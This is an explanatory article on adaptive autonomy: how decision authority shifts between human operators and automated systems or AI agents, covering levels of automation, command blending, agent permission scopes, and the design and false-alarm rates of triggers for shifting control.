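# Adaptive Autonomy: Shifting Decision Authority Between AI and Human Operators Under Adverse Conditions

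## Who does what when people and machines share a task

In adaptive autonomy, control of a task moves between a machine and a person during the work, according to criteria the designers set beforehand. The older engineering literature calls it adaptive automation. Designers usually intend it for problems such as a sensor failing or the person in charge suddenly having more to do than anyone could manage.

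Control also shifts between pilots and automation on a routine airline flight. Either can handle lateral navigation (left and right), vertical navigation (up and down), or both. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes how this division of work changes during a flight. The pilots usually handle both functions during takeoff. In the climb, they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to the automation. In cruise, they often hand over both, and during the descent they may take one back.

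A workable design has to settle when the pilots and the automation each do a job, as well as which of them does it. If designers had to assign two functions once for the whole flight, they would have four options, none of them practical: the pilots do both, the automation does both, or each takes one, in either arrangement.

### Why engineers gave up a fixed division

Engineers call the division of work between people and machines function allocation, and for a long time they made it a one-off decision. One method was to compare people with machines and give each function to whichever was better at it. The best-known aid for this is a list, edited by Paul Fitts in 1951, of what each does better: humans at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines at responding fast, doing repetitive work and doing many things at once. Other designers automated whatever they could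 and left the rest to people, or chose whichever was cheaper. All these methods produce a static allocation, in which the person or machine given a function keeps it. Inagaki objects that whichever was judged better may not be better at every moment, because people tire and work less well under time pressure.

The alternative came out of a project that the US Air Force sponsored at the University of Illinois in 1974. *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations* (Chien, Davis and colleagues, 1975) describes the project's test bed, a simulated twin-jet fighter with a fuel system of tanks, pumps and valves. On an observer's instructions, a program named Gremlin jammed valves, set engines on fire or shut them down. A computer aid, meant to relieve an overloaded pilot, detected the failures, dealt with the most critical one first and checked whether the repair had worked.

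But the pilot could operate the same pumps and valves as the computer. William Rouse, an engineer on the project, later recalled that the two sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The team had begun with the technology and had given little thought to how pilots would interact with it. The conflicts made the team ask who should do what, and the Fitts list was little help because either the pilot or the computer could do many of the tasks adequately. Rouse saw no reason to assign such a task permanently to one of them. An early paper by Rouse, *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, already contrasts static with dynamic allocation, and competitive with cooperative intelligence.

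Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) then gave the idea a mathematical form in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, treating the cockpit as a queue. Tasks arrive at random, and two very different and imperfect servers, the pilot and the computer, handle them while communicating imperfectly. The problem is when to switch the computer on and off. One solution in the queueing literature they reviewed starts the second server when more than *M* tasks are outstanding and stops it when *m* or fewer remain. With *M* = 3 and *m* = 0, the computer would start at the fourth outstanding task and stop when none was left. The gap between the two numbers reduces switching, which carries a penalty.

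In *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, Chu and Rouse (1979) proposed a kind of threshold policy in which the computer serves as a backup, accepting work when the human's load becomes excessive and returning it when the load is acceptable again.

### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages of a task that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Inagaki gives cockpit examples of these stages.

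Automation that acquires information includes both sensors, such as radar, and filters that withhold information. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew at a bad moment. Automation therefore affects what the pilots know even at this stage, which seems the most harmless.

Analysis turns raw data into more useful information. An enhanced ground proximity warning system combines the aircraft's position with a terrain database, and the cockpit display can then show the ground in red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft. This status display shows the situation and leaves the response to the pilot. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system also selects a decision. When it predicts a collision, it issues a command, such as "climb", and the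 pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. The system cannot fly the manoeuvre itself, so the pilots carry out this last stage.

Leaving that last stage to people has its own risks. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted immediately to a ground warning and tried to climb, but did not retract the speed brake they had extended to descend. The aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the brake automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together.

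Each stage can have its own degree of automation. Researchers describe that degree with a scale that originated in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases the later, simplified version that Inagaki uses.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does the whole task |
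| 2 | Presents the full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one action |
| 5 | Carries out the recommended action if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for a report |
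| 10 | Acts alone and disregards the human |

The important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the machine needs a person's approval before it acts, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it. The two levels can look almost the same in use, because in both the person sees a proposal and can reject it. The choice between them matters most when the operator is overloaded, unconscious or cut off, and so is unlikely to respond.

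A ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft operates at level 6. The computer first gives a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, makes the same distinction between authority that requires approval and authority subject to an override, and warns that a human override may come too late or destabilise the system.

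Miller also points out that the scale describes how much authority the machine has but includes little about the job to which that authority applies. He gives the example of a subordinate who books travel. The boss might ask only to get to Los Angeles on Monday, or might also name the booking site, ask for a non-stop flight and specify a car and hotel. The first instruction leaves far more to the subordinate, even if the boss approves the final booking in both cases. Spending limits matter too, since a subordinate who can commit $5,000 has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100. A statement that a system "operates at level 5" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies which tasks and resources the system controls.

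### Sharing, trading and changing the arrangement

People and machines share control when they work on one function at the same time. The machine may extend what the person can do, as power steering does, or reduce the person's workload, as a lane-keeping system does by adding a little torque to the driver's steering. They may also split the function, with the driver steering while cruise control manages the speed. They trade control when one party performs the whole function for a while and then the other takes over. Trading requires more of the machine, which must be able to replace the human completely during its turn. It also requires a handover, when one party has to pick up what the other was doing.

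An allocation is dynamic if it can change during operation. It is adaptive only if it also includes criteria for deciding whether, when and how to reallocate a function. Inagaki gives an example of an allocation that is dynamic but not adaptive. A crew flying north has programmed an automatic landing on Runway 01. Because of strong south winds, the air traffic controller tells them to use Runway 19 instead, which they have to approach from the other side, over mountains. Runway 19 lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so the pilots disengage the autopilot and fly by hand under time pressure. This shift from machine to human control is not based on any criterion concerning performance, safety or workload, and it gives the pilots more work at a stressful moment.

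In adaptable automation, only the human may change how much the machine does. The ordinary flight described at the start is adaptable as long as the pilots do all the switching. Playbook, the software for uncrewed aircraft that Miller describes, is also adaptable. An operator can command it to overfly a target and let it plan the route, or can specify the route waypoint by waypoint, and can switch between the two at will. Researchers do not strictly distinguish "adaptable" from "adaptive". Miller presents Playbook as a form of adaptive automation, and Inagaki also counts schemes in which the human always has the final say as adaptive. The narrower term, "adaptable", is still useful because a scheme that only a human can adjust depends on that human having the time and attention to adjust it.

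### Authority, ability and responsibility

Whether a shift of control makes sense depends on each party's ability, authority and responsibility, which everyday speech tends to confuse. A party has the ability to do a task if it can perceive the situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out, and has enough time and equipment to do so. Authority is permission to control the task or, separately, to change who controls it. An autopilot that flies the aircraft but cannot engage itself has only the right to control. Responsibility is the duty to see that the task goes well and the liability to answer for it afterwards. For a machine, that responsibility falls on the people and organisations that built it or put it to use.

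A sound design keeps ability, authority and responsibility in proportion. No one's authority over a task should exceed their ability to do it, and no one's responsibility should exceed their ability or authority. A driver who must answer for an emergency manoeuvre that no human could perform in time has responsibility without ability. A pilot who has lost consciousness still has the authority to fly the aircraft but has lost the ability. The reverse happened at Cali, where a computer might have been able to retract the speed brake but had no authority to do it.

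A person's or machine's ability to do a task can change within seconds, but authority and responsibility normally stay where a designer, an employer or the law put them. Adaptive autonomy is an attempt to match authority to ability as conditions change. It covers only the recognised right to decide, and whoever holds the relevant information may have the real influence over a decision.

### Adverse conditions

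Adverse conditions are circumstances that lower the performance of the machine, the human or both. Sorting them by what they impair helps show who can usefully take control.

When the machine is impaired, the natural response is to shift decision authority towards the human. The impairment can be a jammed valve, a dead sensor or missing equipment on the ground. At Runway 19, for example, ground equipment was missing, but the autopilot itself worked properly.

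When the human operator is impaired, the natural response is to shift authority to the machine. Fatigue and overload are the usual causes of impairment, but a rested, competent person can also run out of time. If an engine fails late in the takeoff roll, a pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abort and begin to stop the aircraft. Automation can also contribute to the impairment, because long periods of watching a machine do the work can erode a person's skill and awareness, making them slow or wrong when they take back control. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

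Sometimes the human and the machine both work well but the link between them is poor. A submersible without a cable may send its operator only slow video or sonar images, which makes steering by hand practically impossible. One solution is to let the vehicle run by itself, which in the early days meant following simple pre-programmed courses or homing on a target. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, instead superimposed a "predictor" on the slow images. In simulations, this better information gave operators good control without shifting any authority to the vehicle.

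The hardest cases impair several things at once. In the Illinois simulator, the failures alone were demanding, and Chien and colleagues wrote that adding a side task left the pilot "more than occupied". An adversary can create such a combination by jamming the link and deceiving the sensors while the operator is busy elsewhere. Neither the operator nor the automation may then be fit to take control. A rule that returns the aircraft to the pilot whenever a sensor fails works only if the pilot has attention to spare, and a rule based only on the pilot's workload may hand the aircraft to an autopilot with bad data.

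## How authority is moved by degrees

When a pilot is overloaded or a sensor has partly failed, it may not be suitable to have the autopilot either fully on or fully off. Designers have therefore added settings in between. They may give the machine a few modes, mix the human's commands with the machine's in adjustable proportions, or set the machine's authority separately for each part of the job.

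### Modes

Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, has a radar that can track more than 100 targets, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew can choose how much of the response to automate by selecting a mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the modes.

With manual identification, a sailor examines each radar track (the system's record of a detected object) and labels it friend, unknown or hostile based on the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a friend-or-foe query. The crew can pass parts of this work to the computer by activating rules called doctrines, singly or together. One sends the query automatically within a chosen area, another assigns the identity, and another removes weather clutter and other false tracks from the display.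 Under the Auto SM (Standard Missile) doctrine, the computer picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew, who decide whether to fire. Under Auto-Special, the computer fires by itself at threats that meet set parameters, though a person can halt the engagement.

The step from Auto SM to Auto-Special crosses the main boundary on the ten-level scale, from the machine needing human approval to the machine acting unless a human vetoes it. The doctrines also limit where the machine may act and against which targets, so Auto-Special gives the machine much less authority with narrow parameters than with broad ones.

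The US Army's Patriot missile system has closely matching modes, and its history shows that a mode's name can reveal little about who decides. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In some of them, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a track that the computer had misidentified. CSET connects this to Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default, rote training and the system's earlier success, all of which encouraged operators to trust it. The operators held the decision authority, but real authority, meaning effective influence over the decision, lay largely with the computer's classification.

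Designers usually decide by judgment how many modes to offer and what each one hands over. Robinson (2021), in *Variable autonomy assignment algorithms for human-robot interactions*, proposed deriving the levels of autonomy from data. The method divides a job into a sequence of subtasks that either a person or a program can do, ranks the programs by how often they fail, and bases the levels on that ranking, giving priority to the most reliable programs. In a test in which a robot picked up and placed objects, users could choose good levels fairly easily. Because the ranking works only for subtasks in a fixed sequence, Robinson also developed a version that minimises the expected time, expense or loss of accuracy across the whole plan.

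### Blending two commands

Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco, two roboticists, wanted a robot that could operate between modes as well as in them. They called this sliding scale autonomy, and described it in *Blending Human and Robot Inputs for Sliding Scale Autonomy* (2005). Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa later gave the idea the general form that roboticists call policy blending, a policy being a rule for choosing the next movement. In its simplest version, the robot carries out a weighted average:

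command = *a* × human input + (1 − *a*) × machine input

The human has full control when *a* is 1, and the machine has full control when *a* is 0. A switch between manual and automatic control is the special case in which *a* is always either 0 or 1. Some papers, such as *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), attach the weight to the machine instead.

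Designers of powered wheelchairs have widely used this formula. Suppose a chair is heading for a pillar, and the user steers 20 degrees to the left while the machine steers 20 degrees to the right. Counting left as negative, equal weights give 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0, and the chair drives straight into the pillar.

Unequal weights prevent a collision only when one side has almost full control. The blended heading is 20 × (1 − 2*a*) degrees, so if the chair has to turn at least 15 degrees to clear the pillar, every weight between 1/8 and 7/8 causes a collision. A smooth handover is also dangerous, because moving *a* gradually from 1 to 0 swings the chair's heading across the pillar.

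Trautman (2015) notes in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. This happens here because the safe headings lie in two separate ranges. If they formed one unbroken range, as on a gentle bend with no obstacles, any mixture of two safe headings would also be safe.

The underlying fault, on Trautman's account, is that the machine settles on its one best path without considering where the user wants to go, and averages the two only afterwards. Trautman shows that the blending formula follows from treating the machine's plan as a bell curve with a single peak. The human's weight is then

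*a* = *σ* / (*σ* + *γ*)

where *σ* measures how uncertain the machine is about its own path and *γ* how far it may depart from the operator's. A less certain machine gives more weight to the human, which seems sensible. But a curve with one peak cannot represent "left or right, but not straight on". Trautman's alternative keeps several possible paths open and looks for the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. In the wheelchair example, the machine could keep the leftward path as a candidate and choose it once the user turned left.

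Policy shaping also avoids averaging. The human's input alters the machine's plan, and only the machine's output drives the robot. According to *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023), policy shaping takes more computing, and users have reported feeling less comfortable with it even where it performed better.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three rules for sharing control of a robot arm between a person and a machine. Fourteen people used a gamepad to help the arm with tasks such as putting cups on plates. When they did nothing, the arm was controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When they intervened, takeover gave them full control of the arm's movement, while the equal blend set *a* at 0.5. The agreement-weighted blend gave the machine a weight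 of 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos *θ*)), where *θ* is the angle between the two commanded movements. This weight is above 0.99 when the movements point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and below 0.01 when they are opposed.

| Who controlled the arm | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Human alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
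| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Agreement-weighted blend | 75.0% | 67.2% |

In simulation, the equal blend did no better than the human alone and did not reduce workload. Zhou and colleagues suspect this was because one task required people to push steadily against the model's movement, a milder version of the wheelchair problem. On the real robot, which 13 of the participants used, all three rules did better than the human alone, and takeover had the highest success rate. Blending had no consistent advantage over a plain switch, at least in a small group doing four tasks.

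The agreement formula would also save the wheelchair, but by taking it to the right when the user steered left. The two headings are 40 degrees apart, which the formula treats as close agreement, so the machine gets about 99% of the weight. This result depends on a seemingly minor choice about how to express the commands. If the designer applied the same formula to the steering corrections alone, 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right would count as exact opposites, and the user would get nearly all the weight.

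Choosing the weight is therefore the hard part, as *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) also warns. Droge and Egerstedt, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, point out that an operator who sets it by hand must track the task's difficulty, the robot's abilities and its progress all at once. They also describe a scheme that calculates the weight from the level of threat and gives the machine more control as the threat rises. The rule in *BlenDAgger* (2026), which concerns robots that learn from human corrections, gives the human more control when the robot's situation is unlike its training data, when the two commands diverge or when the human pushes the controls hard.

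Both rules are reasonable, but they can conflict under adverse conditions. For example, an attack that also feeds the sensors false data raises both the threat and the machine's uncertainty.

### A different level for each part of the job

A weighted average also requires quantities that can take intermediate values. Zhou and colleagues blended the movements of the robot's arm but wrote separate rules for its gripper, which is either open or closed. After a person opened or closed the gripper, the model had to wait before it could reverse the change; on the real robot, the wait was five seconds. Decisions such as whether to fire a missile also have no intermediate option. For these decisions, designers can vary the machine's authority by stage or by type of action.

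The US Army's THAAD system for intercepting ballistic missiles divides authority by stage. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe it as highly automated in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, while a person controls the decision's execution. They recommend high automation for gathering and analysing information, but prefer a moderate level for decisions unless the automation is perfectly reliable, which it rarely is.

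Authority can also differ from one object to the next. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski describe a design in which a ship's crew and its computer both continuously assess every track. At the lowest level, the crew can see the computer's assessment by pressing a key. At the next, the computer alerts the crew when its assessment differs from theirs. Above that, it acts and notifies them so that they can intervene, and at the top level it takes over the task entirely. To relieve an overloaded crew, the system can move some tracks to a higher level for a particular task, such as identification, and leave the rest to the crew. The amount of automation then depends on how many tracks are moved, and the crew can keep the difficult ones.

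A newer design comes from TNO, the Dutch applied-research organisation where de Greef and Arciszewski also worked. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, planned the control of a fleet of uncrewed naval vessels. They used an eight-level scale adapted from NASA, whose numbers do not match those of the ten-level scale, and built two interfaces:

- At level 4, "task delegation", the machine ranks possible tasks and the human selects one. If the human selects nothing within a set time, the machine goes ahead with its own proposal.
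- At level 6, "goal delegation", the human supplies goals. The machine works out the tasks, starts the best one and informs the human, who can intervene only after it has begun.

Two experts in naval operations tried both interfaces in a scenario that grew from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level suited every situation, so the team combined them. In the combined pattern, the machine gathers, filters and first interprets information at level 6, giving reasons for its interpretation and letting the operator see the unfiltered data. For decisions, it drops to level 4 and proposes ranked actions, which the operator can replace with others. The machine carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the vessels apart, but needs the operator's approval for safety-critical or escalatory actions.

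Two more experts evaluated the new interface and also preferred different levels for different steps. In all, four people judged interfaces in a scenario. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the pattern's claimed benefits.

The design also has a weakness that is not clear from its level names. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe level 4 as keeping the human "in the loop", and their summary of the pattern allows critical actions only after human approval. But their more detailed specification lets the machine take such an action either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out without a response. In effect the human has only a veto, which is of little use to an operator who is overloaded or whose link to the vessel an enemy has jammed. For escalatory actions, it would be safer for the machine to do nothing when the time runs out, although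 that could leave a vessel undefended.

### Permissions for AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out work with software tools, raise the same design problem in offices. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate autonomy, which is how far an agent works without a human, from agency, which is what it can see and affect. A single level tends to combine the two. They give each five levels, and an agent can be high on one and low on the other.

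| Level | Autonomy: what the human does | Scope: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands each subtask | Reason about material it is given |
| 2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Use safe local tools |
| 3 | Confirms the direction of the agent's plan | Read outside sources |
| 4 | Approves consequential actions | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Monitors and can intervene | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

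An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings for staff has high autonomy but can only read its outside sources. Another agent might be able to change official records but have little autonomy, because an official must order each change. Safin and Balta argue that designers should trade off an agent's autonomy against the scope of what it can do. People catch fewer of an agent's errors when it works alone, so its scope should shrink to what it can handle reliably.

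Designers can adjust autonomy with checkpoints, where the agent always stops for a person, or with escalation, where it stops only if it judges it should. They can adjust scope by adding or removing tools. They can also restrict the inputs a tool accepts, or make the agent write a draft that someone must confirm before it becomes official.

Safin and Balta apply these methods to a public-sector organisation that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first an expert had to approve each dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers removed that checkpoint and let the agent send documents by itself, at autonomy level 5. If the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, the document goes to an expert and autonomy drops to level 4 for that item, but the agent's scope does not change. Escalation depends on the confidence score being right, so a document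 misclassified with high confidence still goes out. Restrictions built into a tool are more reliable because the tool rejects a forbidden request whatever the model does.

Permissions can also change with outside conditions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system in which whoever deploys an agent sets a ceiling on its authority. Below that ceiling, the agent's permissions widen or narrow according to the evidence that currently supports them. For example, if a trading agent has been shown to work well in calm markets and markets become turbulent, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. The system can then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations. New evidence can restore the permissions.

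Narrowing an agent's authority takes some care because the agent may already have set actions in motion. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order and queues it, then reduces the agent's trading limit. If the system relied on the old approval, it would still execute the order. Shajari therefore gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. Once version 42 is in force, an order approved under version 41 can't be executed until it is approved again. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, and the protection works only if the system detects that conditions have changed.

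### What one number hides

Shajari's mathematics makes an old objection to scales of automation precise. One set of permissions counts as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. By that definition, some sets can't be ranked against each other. For example, one agent might be allowed to trade up to $10,000 without approval, while another is allowed to trade up to $100,000 but needs approval for every order. Neither has strictly less authority, so ranking them on a single scale requires first deciding how much a human's approval is worth in dollars.

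Human-factors researchers have raised related doubts about levels of automation in general. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue on the subject, which opens with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University about the presumptions behind such frameworks. A single level can also include different ways of sharing control. Researchers on Northwestern University's *Dynamic Allocation of Autonomy* project tried several at the same autonomy level and found that users preferred different ones.

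A single number is still easy to set and explain, and it works well enough when it governs one function, the machine's scope stays fixed, and the intermediate settings are safe. A lane-keeping system on an open road meets those conditions, but the wheelchair approaching the pillar and an AI agent about to gain access to a payment system do not.

A drawback of replacing one number with several is that someone has to remember them all. Van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion, where operators may misunderstand who is in control, among the disadvantages of their mixed pattern. On their vessels, an operator could authorise an escalatory action by doing nothing, believing it was waiting for approval when a countdown was running.

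## When control shifts and whether shifting helps

Any scheme for shifting control needs a trigger, which is an event, measurement or prediction that causes the shift. The rule for a trigger can be simple. For example, the computer takes over the fuel system if an engine fails, and the pilot takes it back if the pilot's workload falls below a set value. It is harder to find a condition that a computer can detect early enough to be useful without frequent false alarms.

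### Events, measurements and predictions

Inagaki sorts triggers into three families, based on critical events, measurements and models.

For the first family, designers list events that are likely to overload the operator, and the computer monitors for them. For example, a combat aircraft might activate all its defences when it begins a "pop-up" attack, climbing from low altitude to release a weapon. The computer's response depends on which of three logics the designers chose.

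| Event logic | What the computer does when the event occurs | Level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Takes over without human approval | 7 or higher |
| Executive | Prepares the change, then waits for a person to approve it | 5 |
| Automated display | Takes over the display work it classes as non-critical, so that the person can concentrate on the rest | 7 or higher |

Inagaki gives automated display logic, which sounds like the mildest of the three, as high a level as emergency logic. The computer decides which tasks are non-critical, usually without the operator's involvement.

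Event triggers are the easiest to build because they require no theory of how people think. But they work only for events the designers foresaw, and they treat all operators alike, even though the same engine fire may overwhelm one pilot and not another.

Measurements can take such differences into account. A computer can track how well an operator is doing the job, signs of mental effort such as heart rate and pupil size, or the condition of the machine. A trigger based on performance fires only after performance has dropped. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* puts the lag at tens of seconds to many minutes. Bodily signals respond faster, but they also respond to things other than mental effort. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, note that even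 walking around can disturb them.

The third family uses models to estimate the operator's state now or in the near future. Some, such as Rouse's, treat the pilot as a server with a queue of tasks. Others predict which tasks will interfere with each other. For example, two verbal tasks are harder to combine than a verbal task and a spatial one. A good model may also reveal leading indicators, or early signs of trouble. In an experiment by Kaber and Riley, worsening performance on a secondary task triggered help with the main one. Such a trigger can act before any harm is done, but only if the model is accurate.

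Designers can also combine families, for example by requiring both a drop in performance and a sign of high workload before control shifts. O'Hara and Higgins found some support for combining triggers, but too little research to recommend a particular combination.

### Robot health

*Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots* (Braun, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that combines measurement with prediction to decide who should steer a mobile robot. The method shifts control using basic measures that Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2022.

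The method starts from "robot vitals", which are signs of trouble comparable to a patient's pulse or temperature. Braun and colleagues used three: how fast the robot is approaching its next waypoint, how sharply it jolts up and down, and how noisy its laser scanner's readings are. A formula converts each vital into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning that its performance has degraded. The computer then adds these probabilities and scales the sum to get an overall probability, *P*. Robot health over a period is

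*H* = ∫ (1 − *P*) d*t*

A robot with no sign of trouble for five seconds therefore scores 5, and one with *P* at 0.4 throughout scores 3.

The computer decides who should steer by simulating the next five seconds under different divisions of control, using models of the robot, its software and its operator. It applies the division with the highest predicted health for a quarter of a second, then repeats the process. One version chooses between fully manual and fully automatic control, while the other can choose any weighted average of the two commands.

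If predicted health changes linearly as weight moves from the human to the machine, giving all the weight to one of them does as well as any blend, which is a reason to prefer a simple switch. A blend can do better only where the relationship is curved.

Braun and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation with four kinds of trouble:

- In one area, severe scanner noise cut the software to 20% of its normal range of speeds.
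- In another, the operator was distracted and fell to 20%, while milder noise left the software with 60%.
- In a third, a controller fault cut the software to 20%.
- A fourth area had uneven ground, which the operator knew about and the robot's software did not.

With both versions, the robot reached its goal and avoided the uneven ground. The computer gave the software most or all of the control when the operator was distracted, and favoured the operator when noise or the fault impaired the software. Neither manual nor automatic control alone gave the best predicted health for the whole trip.

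That last result is weaker than it sounds. The computer chose each division of control to maximise predicted health, and its options included full manual and full automatic control, so it could hardly score worse than either. The operators were also simulated. Braun and colleagues based the operator models on earlier experiments with people driving robots remotely, but they used the same kind of model to predict the operator's behaviour and to simulate it, and a real operator would be harder to predict. The simulation shows that the method can work when its models are roughly accurate.

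### How often a trigger is wrong

Even an accurate trigger can cause mostly unjustified shifts if adverse conditions are rare. Suppose that they occur in 1% of minutes, and that a trigger detects 95% of those minutes but also fires in 5% of normal ones. Over 10,000 minutes, the results are:

| | Control shifts | Control stays put | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse minutes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal minutes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
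| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 shifts (16%) are justified. The trigger is rarely wrong in any given normal minute, but there are 99 times as many normal minutes as adverse ones.

Better detection would hardly help. Even if a trigger caught all 100 adverse minutes, only 17% of its shifts would be justified. For half of the original trigger's shifts to be justified, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to slightly under 1%. If 20% of minutes were adverse, however, 83% of its shifts would be justified even with a 5% false alarm rate. A trigger tuned in demanding test scenarios may therefore perform badly on a quiet patrol.

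A 95% detection rate is a generous assumption for triggers based on mental workload. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 studies of machine-learning systems that estimate workload. Among the studies that reported accuracy, the average was 85.6% for models tested on the people who had supplied their training data and 80.3% for models tested on new people. One model was 95% accurate within a single level of task difficulty but 54% accurate on a different task. If a trigger were right in 80% of both adverse and normal minutes, the example would have 80 justified shifts and 1,980 unjustified ones, so about 4% of shifts would be justified.

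The harm from an unnecessary shift depends on what the shift does. Changing a display may do little harm, but unexpectedly giving control of a moving vehicle to someone who is looking elsewhere could cause an accident. The false alarm rate needs to be lower when a mistaken shift can do more harm.

Requiring a second reading can reduce unjustified shifts. If the trigger takes two readings a minute and fires only when both indicate trouble, it catches about 90 of the 100 adverse minutes and fires in only about 25 normal ones. The share of justified shifts rises from 16% to 78%. This calculation assumes that errors in the two readings are independent, but a scanner with a dirty lens is likely to be wrong both times.

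### Switching back and forth

A trigger can also fire too often when a measurement hovers around its threshold. O'Hara and Higgins describe a system that changes who does what whenever the operator's performance crosses a set value. If performance crosses that value every few seconds, the division of work changes every few seconds too. Heart rate and other bodily signals are especially likely to cause this problem because they can change quickly. Control rooms have a similar problem with "chattering" alarms, which turn on and off as a reading moves around its limit.

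Switching can itself interfere with the task. Di Nocera and colleagues had students play Tetris with and without an aid that projected where the falling block would land. Switching the aid on or off disrupted the mental rotation needed to place the blocks. The switches followed a fixed schedule, so some may have come at bad moments, but a badly tuned trigger could also switch at the wrong time.

Designers can prevent rapid switching with two thresholds, one for giving the machine more control and a lower one for taking it back, as in the queueing rule that Rouse and colleagues considered in the 1970s. They can also set a dwell time, which is how long a condition must last before control shifts.

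A recent design for air traffic control uses both. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe CODA, a digital assistant for routine jobs such as preparing a standard arrival route. Keeping aircraft apart always remains the human controller's job. CODA has three modes:

- In Manual, it monitors the situation and provides information.
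- In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong, it starts to take over a task and notifies the controller, who can veto this.

To choose a mode, CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both for the present and for the near future. It then takes a weighted average of the two ratings for each factor. If traffic is medium now but should soon be high, equal weights give (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5. The highest of the three averages is the overall score.

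Suppose this score moves between 1.5 and 2 every few seconds. With a single threshold at 2, CODA would keep changing modes. If CODA moved up at 2 and down only at 1, it would move up once and stay there. CODA also changes modes only after the score has stayed past a threshold for a set time, which is at least as long for moving down as for moving up.

A dwell time delays the shift in control. That may be acceptable when traffic builds up over several minutes, but a system that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground can't wait to see whether the danger persists. O'Hara and Higgins found several researchers who warned against rapid changes, but no research that showed the minimum time an arrangement should last.

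People also need time to fit a shift into their own plans. Eight expert controllers took part in the three workshops that shaped CODA. The two at the last workshop said that five seconds was much too short to veto a takeover and suggested 10 or 15. They also wanted to see likely mode changes about five minutes ahead, because a change could affect their strategy. Veyrié and colleagues present these findings as design requirements and did not measure whether CODA improves controllers' performance.

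### When the trigger relies on the failed sensor

Thresholds and dwell times help with readings that fluctuate, but not with readings that are steady and wrong. Inagaki points out that the computer ordering a shift can fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. The danger is greatest when the trigger depends on the same sensor as the automation it is supposed to check.

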